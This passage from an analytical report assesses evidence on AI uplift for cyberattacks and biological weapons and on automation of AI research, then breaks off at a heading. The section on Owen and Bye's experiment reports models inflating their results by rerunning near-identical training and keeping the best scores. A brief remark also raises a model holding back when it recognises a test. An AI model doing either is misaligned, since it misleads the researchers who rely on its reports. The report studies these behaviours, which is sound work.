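Multiplying the phase estimates is sound in principle. Each estimate is the chance that attackers succeed at a phase given that they reached it, so the product equals the chance that they complete the attack, even if the phases aren't independent. The result can be wrong only if the estimates are wrong or the list of phases doesn't fit the attack.

Multiplying success rates across phases makes modest differences look large. If each of seven phases has a 70% chance of success, the overall chance is about 8%. If each has a 93% chance, the overall chance is 60%. A difference of 23 percentage points at each phase thus produces a sevenfold difference overall.

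Errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain that difference. Even if every phase were at the top of its plausible range, the product would be only 0.45. The list of phases doesn't explain it either. Anterola and colleagues left out two phases that Murray and colleagues included: finding the way around the network (85%) and keeping in contact with the compromised machines (90%). Including them lowers the product to 0.064 and widens the gap to more than ninefold.

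Differences between the two attacks explain much more, as we can see by removing phases that the range makes easier or doesn't include:

| Phases counted | Chance of completing them | Ratio of the range result to this |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.084 | 7.2 |
| Without initial access, since the range supplies a way in | 0.14 | 4.3 |
| Also without execution, assuming nothing stops the agent's programs | 0.28 | 2.2 |
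| Also without encrypting files, which belongs to ransomware | 0.35 | 1.7 |

These data can't show whether the remaining difference is due to chance or to Mythos Preview being better than a typical gang at the phases that are left. Chance is possible because six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%.

This reconstruction is rough, since running programs on the range is surely at least a little difficult. But it suggests that most of the gap comes from comparing a defended company with a simulation, and very little from the arithmetic. Anterola and colleagues warn that the phase figures come from a different kind of attack, and they don't use the 0.084 in their estimates of harm.

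It also means neither number is a good estimate of how often Mythos Preview would succeed against a real company. The 0.60 is probably too high for a well-defended one, and the 0.084 contains no information about the model. Testers could get a better estimate by adding defences to a range one at a time, such as monitoring software and then people who respond to alerts, and recording the phase at which each attempt fails. The phase rates and the overall result would then describe the same agent and network, and a forecaster could adjust the phase rates for companies with stronger or weaker defences.

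### From one attack to many

A range measures the success of one attack, but harm also depends on how many attacks there are. Murray and colleagues multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. For ransomware against small companies, their best guesses are ten gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. With a success rate of about 10%, that makes about 200 break-ins a year. If AI allowed twice as many gangs to operate, the number of break-ins would double even if the success rate stayed the same.

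To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark problem. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chances of success, and they disagreed more about those two quantities when the benchmark problem was harder. The number of attackers and the damage were therefore the least certain parts of the forecast, and a cyber range can't test either of them.

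The human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, including phishing and espionage, Murray and colleagues used a language model playing five experts. Its answers implied that the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine. When judging the same scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

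One of the benchmarks Murray and colleagues used also became outdated within months. They chose Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, partly because the best model solved only 55% of them, which left room to describe stronger AI. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench because scores had reached about 93%. At least on that test, models had already reached much of the ability that Murray and colleagues had treated as a future level.

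### Whether Mythos was ahead of the trend

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on a separate index of cyber skills. The ranges and phase estimates don't show whether the model arrived earlier than a forecaster should have expected. The index combines about 15 benchmarks using the same general method as the ECI, and the trend is a straight line through the scores since early 2025. A forecaster who extended that line would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview in about November 2026 instead of April.

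The lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Its 90% interval of 3 to 13 months overlaps with the interval of 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5's lead, and the trend is based on only a little more than a year of data.

Some people doubted that Mythos Preview was special because it seemed no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives two reasons for this impression. Some early comparisons used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so the scores could hardly show a large difference in ability. The gap became clear with newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure how well a model exploits known flaws. Results on the Institute's ranges also contributed to Mythos Preview's lead.

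Most of the index's benchmarks measure exploitation and only one measures defence, so it can't show whether reconnaissance or evasion improved by a similar amount. The seven-month lead is measured against earlier cyber scores, so it doesn't by itself show that cyber skills pulled ahead of general capability. The evidence for that is the rough comparison with the general ECI, on which the closely related Fable 5 was almost exactly on trend.

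Skill at exploitation can also change the value of other skills. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks used Mythos Preview to check their own software and found that it could combine several minor flaws into one serious exploit. A forecast that rated each flaw separately would have missed the danger of combining them.

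## Biological weapons: written knowledge and laboratory skill

Researchers can check estimates for separate phases of a cyberattack against whole attacks on a simulated network, but nobody can run the equivalent test for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues point out that even studying AI assistance with weapons might break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers usually measure how much AI helps with harmless stand-in tasks. The public evidence consists of written tests, a few trials with such tasks, and surveys of experts.

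Analysts divide the risk into broad stages because AI should help with some much more than others. Anterola and colleagues use six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. The main barrier to planning is getting information, which language models are good at supplying. Later stages depend more on access to materials, on getting past suppliers' checks and on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally learn by doing. For example, an experienced biologist can see that cells look unhealthy but may struggle to explain how they can tell.

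Under the product rule, help with one stage can raise the overall chance only so far. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and all the other stages together succeed 0.2% of the time, which gives 0.1% overall. Perfect planning would only double that to 0.2%, while a fivefold improvement in the other stages would raise it to 0.5% and leave room for more. This is why analysts call practical skill the bottleneck. But help with planning still matters, since in this example it could double the risk.

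People can also complete some stages in more than one way. Anterola and colleagues warn that a calculation that includes only one route per stage therefore understates the risk.

### Written tests that models pass

The best-known test of practical knowledge in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers how to carry out virology experiments and what to do when they go wrong. Anterola and colleagues report that experts score about 22% on average, compared with about 41% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 52% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, released in early 2025, did better than 94% of experts. That percentage is o3's rank among experts rather than its test score, and even GPT-5.5 gets almost half of the questions wrong.

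*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model tested on the VCT, says the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. It describes the result as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. Scores from different reports may not be comparable. The Beam model answered only the 107 of 279 questions that don't require images. On a companion test about human pathogens, each expert answered only the questions that matched their expertise, so the human and AI scores come from different sets of questions.

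Another common test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the source of the multiple-choice biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models. A model can do fairly well on those questions by always picking the longest answer, so a moderately good score means little. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes the VCT as much more informative, partly because it was designed to test tacit knowledge.

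Both tests measure how well a model answers questions written by experts. A beginner might not know what to ask, or might describe the problem so badly that the model answers a different question. They might also fail to notice a wrong answer, or understand a correct one but lack the manual skill to follow it. SecureBio, which helped create the VCT, wrote in *2025 in Review* that it is still an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

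Trials in which people write plans come a little closer to the real problem. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of Anthropic's, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. An outside firm graded the plans. The trial tests uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI than with the best other means, but it is small and nobody has to carry out the plan.

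Results from written trials are inconsistent. In 2024 the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans produced with and without a language model. In Anthropic's later trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 raised scores for written protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97. The next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. Yet VCT scores rose across the three models, from about 35% to 38% to 42%. Anterola and colleagues note that the uplift figures come from small samples without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. A model might also have held back if it recognised the trial as a test.

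### A trial with 153 beginners

The strongest evidence about laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading AI models. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The people who judged their work didn't know who had used AI.

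The five tasks used harmless materials and together represented the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of them made up the core sequence of tasks. In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group.

The AI group could use o3 from the first day, and the models' safety filters were off. o3 had outperformed 94% of experts on the VCT, a written test. Access to expert-level answers evidently did not enable beginners to work at an expert level in the laboratory.

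Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group typically finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are also consistent with AI having no effect or making success less likely.

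If AI multiplied success by 1.42 at each of three tasks, it would multiply success on the whole sequence by 2.9. In the same statistical model, the estimated gain for the core sequence was only a factor of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so multiplying the gain on a typical task would have greatly overstated the effect on the sequence.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. People who reach a late step have also passed the earlier ones, so these results are far from independent and are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. The analysis that accounts for this gives an 81% to 96% chance, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

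### What the trial can rule out

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. Only 4 of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, so the group's true success rate was probably below 13%. From the two groups' results, a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI on the success rate is about −10 to +7 percentage points, so a gain of 10 points or more is unlikely under the same conditions.

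The trial cannot rule out smaller effects that might still matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected, which left few successes to compare. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The conditions also differed from those of a real project in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Both would make success more likely than in reality. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI and weren't allowed to study outside the sessions, whereas a determined person could spend much longer on both.

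The result is weak evidence about the models of 2026. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of the trial, and GPT-5.5 has since scored about 11 points higher on the VCT. Participants also lost time because models made mistakes when analysing genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues say that newer systems built for biology make fewer such mistakes, and they warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Better models could avoid these mistakes without helping with manual skill, so only a new trial could show how much of the gap has closed.

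Beginners may also be the wrong people to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people with some expertise will benefit from AI before novices do, and points out that the people behind past biological attacks were not novices. If people with some expertise do benefit first, uplift to novices is a late warning sign. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an ongoing debate. The trial can't settle it because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience.

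### Whether laboratory skill can be put into words

In a 2025 paper for RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue against presuming that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. In their view, much of what experts call tacit can be put into words, and current models can already guide users through difficult laboratory work. They want new benchmarks that test whether models can provide this guidance. If they are right, the later stages are much less protected than analysts have assumed, because a language model could teach the missing skill.

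The VCT scores support part of this argument. The test aims to cover what experts learn at the bench, and models outscore most experts on it. Bengio and colleagues also accept that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. But a model can give good advice that a beginner still can't act on, and the risk depends on whether beginners can act on it.

The main reply comes from Hong and colleagues, who found that people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how a movement should look. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group lost confidence that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who used AI more were no better at keeping cells alive. This suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and that benchmark questions overstate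 how useful a model is to someone who can't judge its answers.

Yet the trial also counts against the traditional view of tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher because it relies on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye. Some people could therefore learn the skill without a mentor, though text may not have been the best way to teach it.

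Participants did much worse at assembling genetic material, mainly because they needed the model to analyse sequences and choose materials, and it often got these wrong. At least part of the bottleneck in the trial was therefore intellectual work rather than manual skill, and general progress in AI might well improve that work. Anterola and colleagues treat the assumption that tacit knowledge offers protection as time-limited. That seems reasonable, although the studies they cite show AI assisting with parts of laboratory work, not with a complete weapons project.

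AI may also remove some of the barrier without anyone learning the skill. AI systems can now operate some laboratory equipment, and others use smart glasses to coach people as they work. If machines take over delicate steps, the relevant capability will be robotics or automation, and written tests would give little warning of it.

### Biological design models as a separate route

Biological design models learn from data such as protein sequences, and propose new molecules or predict how existing ones behave. They are useful for developing medicines, but some could also help design something harmful. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) treats them as a separate threat from chatbots that provide information and plans.

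Progress in biological design models need not follow general capability. A design model that can't write an email or solve an equation can still improve because researchers collect better biological data. The Epoch Capabilities Index would not reflect that improvement, so someone who tracked only general-purpose models could miss it. Nor would a stall in chatbots be a reason to assume that design models had stalled too.

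Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model designed the whole genome of a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. They also note that designs often fail and need laboratory testing. Using a better design tool still takes practical skill, and the tool may mainly help people who already have that skill do things they otherwise couldn't.

The two routes are starting to merge. General-purpose agents can operate specialised tools, so a user can describe the goal in ordinary language instead of learning the software. General capability may therefore determine who can use the tools, even where it doesn't determine how good they are. Bengio and colleagues say there is little research on how much easier these new interfaces make the tools to use. General models are themselves also getting better at design. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored above the 75th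 percentile of human participants on a test of predicting and designing sequences with particular functions.

Safeguards are also much less common on this route. One survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found some form of safeguard in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. Another found that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. That means about 14% of the best-performing tools were both.

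### What experts expected

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 successful general forecasters about the effects of future AI capabilities. The median forecast was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

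The study's published summaries are somewhat inconsistent about dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* says in one place that respondents expected such capabilities to take "until 2030", and in another that most experts placed them between 2030 and 2040. Either way, the forecasts were too late by about five years or more.

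The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If AI matched the top team by early 2026, their estimate for 2028 rose to 1.5%. These numbers are compatible only if experts thought the capability unlikely to arrive by then. Even if there were no risk at all without it, a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk would account for the whole 0.3%. (Medians from a group don't have to obey this rule exactly, but one person's forecasts do.)

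This does not show that the risk is now 1.5%, because the experts may have pictured a model that could pass a hard test and was also much more useful in the laboratory. A later survey suggests they did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the forecasts of 77 people surveyed after o3's result was known. Their median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The respondents and the definition of an outbreak were somewhat different, but there is no sign that forecasters had raised their estimates fivefold.

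Those 77 people also predicted the outcome of Hong and colleagues' trial before seeing it. These are the median forecasts for completing the core sequence:

| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts expected models to take much longer than they did to become able to answer virologists' questions, and they greatly overestimated how much the answers would help beginners. Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, mainly because they overestimated how often beginners would succeed, with or without AI. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it.

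After learning the result, respondents lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their forecasts were far off in 2025, so these new ones deserve little confidence, but they are precise enough for a new trial to test.

### Why there are no figures for each stage

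Researchers could estimate success rates for each phase of a ransomware attack partly from security companies' reports of real attacks. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same method to biology and concluded that they could not responsibly estimate the rates. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record of how often people succeed at each stage. Experts have to guess, and no later data can show whose guess was right.

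Small errors also grow when a forecaster multiplies the estimates for each stage. If each of six estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 64. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the typical error would still be a factor of about five, as large as the fivefold increase in risk that the experts in Williams and colleagues' study attributed to AI.

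Forecasters could avoid some of this by estimating only how much AI changes each stage, because stages it doesn't affect would drop out of the calculation. But they would still need uplift figures for the stages where AI might matter most, and the available tests mostly cover planning and written troubleshooting. For example, Anterola and colleagues found no test for release. They also found no single biological test that covers the whole process, has been validated by outside experts and still leaves room for models to improve.

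Some researchers have estimated the overall risk without measuring every stage. The summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a complex pathogen and also helped with attack plans. It puts the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.6%, up from 0.1%, while the main text gives 1.0%, up from 0.15%. The risk rises by a factor of six to seven in both versions, but the absolute risk depends on assumptions that nobody can check.

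That scenario also requires a 10-point gain, which is more than Hong and colleagues' results make plausible for beginners using mid-2025 models. A gain that large might be plausible with newer models or for people with more training. Testing this would require repeated laboratory trials with both beginners and people with more training, each finished before the models it tested were out of date.

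## AI research: coding, experiments and judgement

Unlike automating other work, automating AI research could change when every other capability arrives, because better AI systems can do more of the research that leads to still better ones. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* that AI could therefore gain the skills needed for cyberattacks and biological weapons sooner, leaving too little time to measure those skills and test safeguards.

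The speed-up would probably be uneven across fields. Skills that a model can practise inside a computer, such as hacking, stand to gain more than skills that depend on slow laboratory experiments or new robots, so some could arrive before skills that would otherwise have come first. If the pace of progress instead doubled in every field, the order would stay the same, and two skills due a year apart would arrive six months apart.

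### The parts of a research project

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers, who described their work as a cycle of forming a hypothesis, running experiments and studying the results. Choosing a hypothesis was vital but seemed to take little time. Writing and debugging code took much longer, even for senior people. All eight expected AI to speed up research mainly by taking over this engineering work, though they disagreed widely about when.

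Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a newer and more detailed list, with more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running things, analysing results and communicating them. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

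Anthropic has applied this scale to its own research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated level 3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area measured. So AI took part in nearly all the work, but people still closely directed most of it. There is no standard way to make such ratings. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

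### Writing code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Coding was likely to be an early capability because programs can check much of the code automatically.

The 80% is compatible with Claude leading only a quarter of the research. A person can decide what a program should do, divide the job into pieces and check each piece, even if Claude writes every line. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* also points out that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a speed-up.

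Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote 80% of that code, which is more than six times everything an engineer merged in 2024, so most of it must be additional code rather than a replacement for what people used to write. Some of the additional work is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But when people had to write the code themselves, they presumably wrote the most important code first, so the additional code is less valuable on average. Anthropic agrees that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

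Coding isn't a single capability either, since OpenAI's agents still fail at most tasks that involve writing code for the systems that serve its models.

### Running experiments and debugging

AI has improved fastest at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so these figures show clear progress on this task but not that Anthropic now trains its own models 52 times faster.

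OpenAI measures success on tasks that its researchers actually hand to agents. The Argentine news site Infobae reports these rates in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026):

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

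OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. Success rates also vary by type of work. Agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that involved launching a training run, less than half their rate for monitoring one.

In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were 4 to 8 hours long. Whether OpenAI has reached its goal therefore depends on how much human direction its definition allows.

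Even so, the agents are evidently useful. Several OpenAI teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. In a small poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. That comparison closely follows the definition of the "High" capability threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. The blogger therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that OpenAI gave its November model this rating.

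### Choosing what to try

To test research judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, then showed models the work up to each of these points and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's answer was better 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier.

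Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when people chose badly, so it repeated the test on 127 moments when they had chosen well. There the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If w is the share of decisions that people get wrong in this way, the model's overall rate is

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

This reaches 50% when w is 0.68, so the model would choose better than researchers overall only if about two thirds of the researchers' decisions were mistakes. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, but mostly at avoiding detours.

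Agents have done well at choosing their own experiments when someone else supplies the question and a way to score the results. In one project, Anthropic's agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two people working for about a week closed 23%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people combined, and their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

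AI agents have done much worse on open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors might favour their own approach, but they also know the problems better than ordinary reviewers would and can tell whether an answer is good.

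OpenAI's researchers mostly credit people with the ideas behind its models. For GPT-6 Astra, those who worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from text, credited a person with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

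OpenAI's usage data are weak evidence for this. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text its agents produce, but choosing a research question takes far fewer words than writing the code to answer it.

### Interpreting results and judging their worth

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an experiment that tested the whole cycle. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. The researchers compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of that technique's improvement, and 15% after the researchers allowed for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved none of the improvement.

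Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described this in its reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). If a useless method's scores vary by chance with standard deviation s, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5s above the method's true performance. A person who trusted the write-up would waste time on an idea that doesn't work, but checking every claim uses up some of the time the agents save.

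Models can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a good idea. Fable 5.1 probably knew the successful technique from its training data and tried to implement it, but gave up after several negative experiments. One researcher Owen interviewed in 2024 had worried that when an agent reports that an idea failed, it is hard to know whether the idea is bad or the agent made an error.

None of the later models matched the original paper either, even though some had evidently memorised parts of it. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with them. This qualifies the result from Kirgis and colleagues, because agents may be able to write and run all the code for a project and still fail to make a delicate new method work. Since the experiment used only one technique, it can't show how common the problem is.

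Some researchers at OpenAI similarly told the company that agents lack research taste, the sense of which problems matter and which results deserve more work. They also said that agents produce "AI slop" that someone must review closely before using it at a larger scale. But one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### The order in the AI 2027 scenario

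AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes that AI will master coding before research judgement. Its first milestone, in March 2027, is a superhuman coder, which can do the programming of a leading company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher, which can also do the rest of AI research, follows in August. The project has since revised its dates but still expects coding to come first.

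The evidence from 2026 supports this order. Agents do much of the engineering at both Anthropic and OpenAI, while humans still mostly choose the questions and judge the results. It is less clear that the milestones will be only five months apart. The scenario relies partly on superhuman coders speeding up the research needed to reach the second milestone.

OpenAI's figures suggest that March 2027 is too early even for coding. The log-odds of success on 4- to 8-hour tasks rose by 1.28 in seven months. At that rate, agents would reach 80% success on these tasks in about September 2027, and a superhuman coder would have to be far more reliable on much longer projects. The comparison is rough, because the tasks include more than coding and their mix has changed. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, uses a different measure and reaches the opposite conclusion,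 that AI is already speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Both could be right if agents greatly speed up research before they can do any of it reliably alone.

### Whether the remaining human work limits the gain

The argument for a limit is based on the speed-up formula for partly automated work, in which the steps left to people cap the overall gain. Anthropic already has a small version of this problem, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and notes that experiments also need computing power.

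Some human work may also be missing from the lists. The forum post *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* calls work that fits no category the "dark matter" of large projects. Its author expects AI to help most for now by working alongside researchers and giving them faster feedback, not by taking over whole projects.

Anthropic replies that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. If so, each person could direct far more work than before, even if Claude never acquires good research taste.

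Testing more ideas can also make up for choosing them badly. Suppose 10% of a researcher's ideas work and 2% of an agent's do. The researcher needs ten experiments on average for each success, and the agent needs 50. If most of the money goes on writing code, the agent may still be much cheaper. But if each experiment uses $1,000 of computing power, each success takes $10,000 of computing with the researcher's ideas and $50,000 with the agent's. Companies can therefore afford poor judgement in small experiments, but they are likely to rely on people longest for large training runs, where bad ideas are very expensive.

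Epoch AI also raises the possibility that AI systems will make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. For example, they might not need to write memos for each other. A list of what human researchers do now would then be a poor guide to which steps still matter.

### How much AI has sped up research so far

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. The main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that since October 2025 the company's models have improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

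The true uncertainty is larger than that interval. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, which would mean that this assistance alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

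Anthropic staff using its best internal model reported much larger gains, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Under the speed-up formula, a twelvefold gain on a little over half of the work would double the overall pace. But the staff were comparing themselves with having no AI, while METR compared progress with a period when AI already helped somewhat. The staff's estimates may also be too high. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May, it warned that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

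METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says publishing that evidence could help others go faster. He also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

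Anterola and colleagues propose using this kind of measurement to define a capability threshold for automated AI research. Developers would estimate the normal rate of AI progress and strengthen safeguards when a new model clearly breaks the trend. This could detect acceleration without requiring agreement on which research tasks matter. But it would give a warning only after progress had sped up, and outsiders who see only released models would be warned even later.

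### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Progress can become faster without continuing to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They estimated in September that AI had not reached this point.

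As a simplified example, suppose each doubling of AI capability makes research 1.4 times as productive, but the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research because the easy ideas have gone. Each doubling then takes about 1.07 times as long as the last (1.5 / 1.4), and progress gradually slows. If research became 1.6 times as productive instead, each doubling would take about 0.94 times as long as the last, and progress would keep accelerating. Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, since ideas could become harder to find faster than AI improves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such runaway acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

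METR's result does not contradict the September estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but compute was still growing. A company that adopts very useful tools might also double its pace once and then continue at the new rate. Evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would be progress that kept speeding up while staff and compute stayed the same, but AI companies are still adding compute as fast as they can get it.

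## How forecasts of the order have turned out

The order of a forecast should be graded separately from its dates, because a forecaster can get every date wrong and still get the order right. In 2016, AI researchers expected AI to write good school essays by 2026 and to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, by about 2050. AI reached the first milestone in about 2023 and the second in 2025. The forecast dates were about three and 25 years too late, but the essays came first, as expected.

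### Ten milestones from 2016

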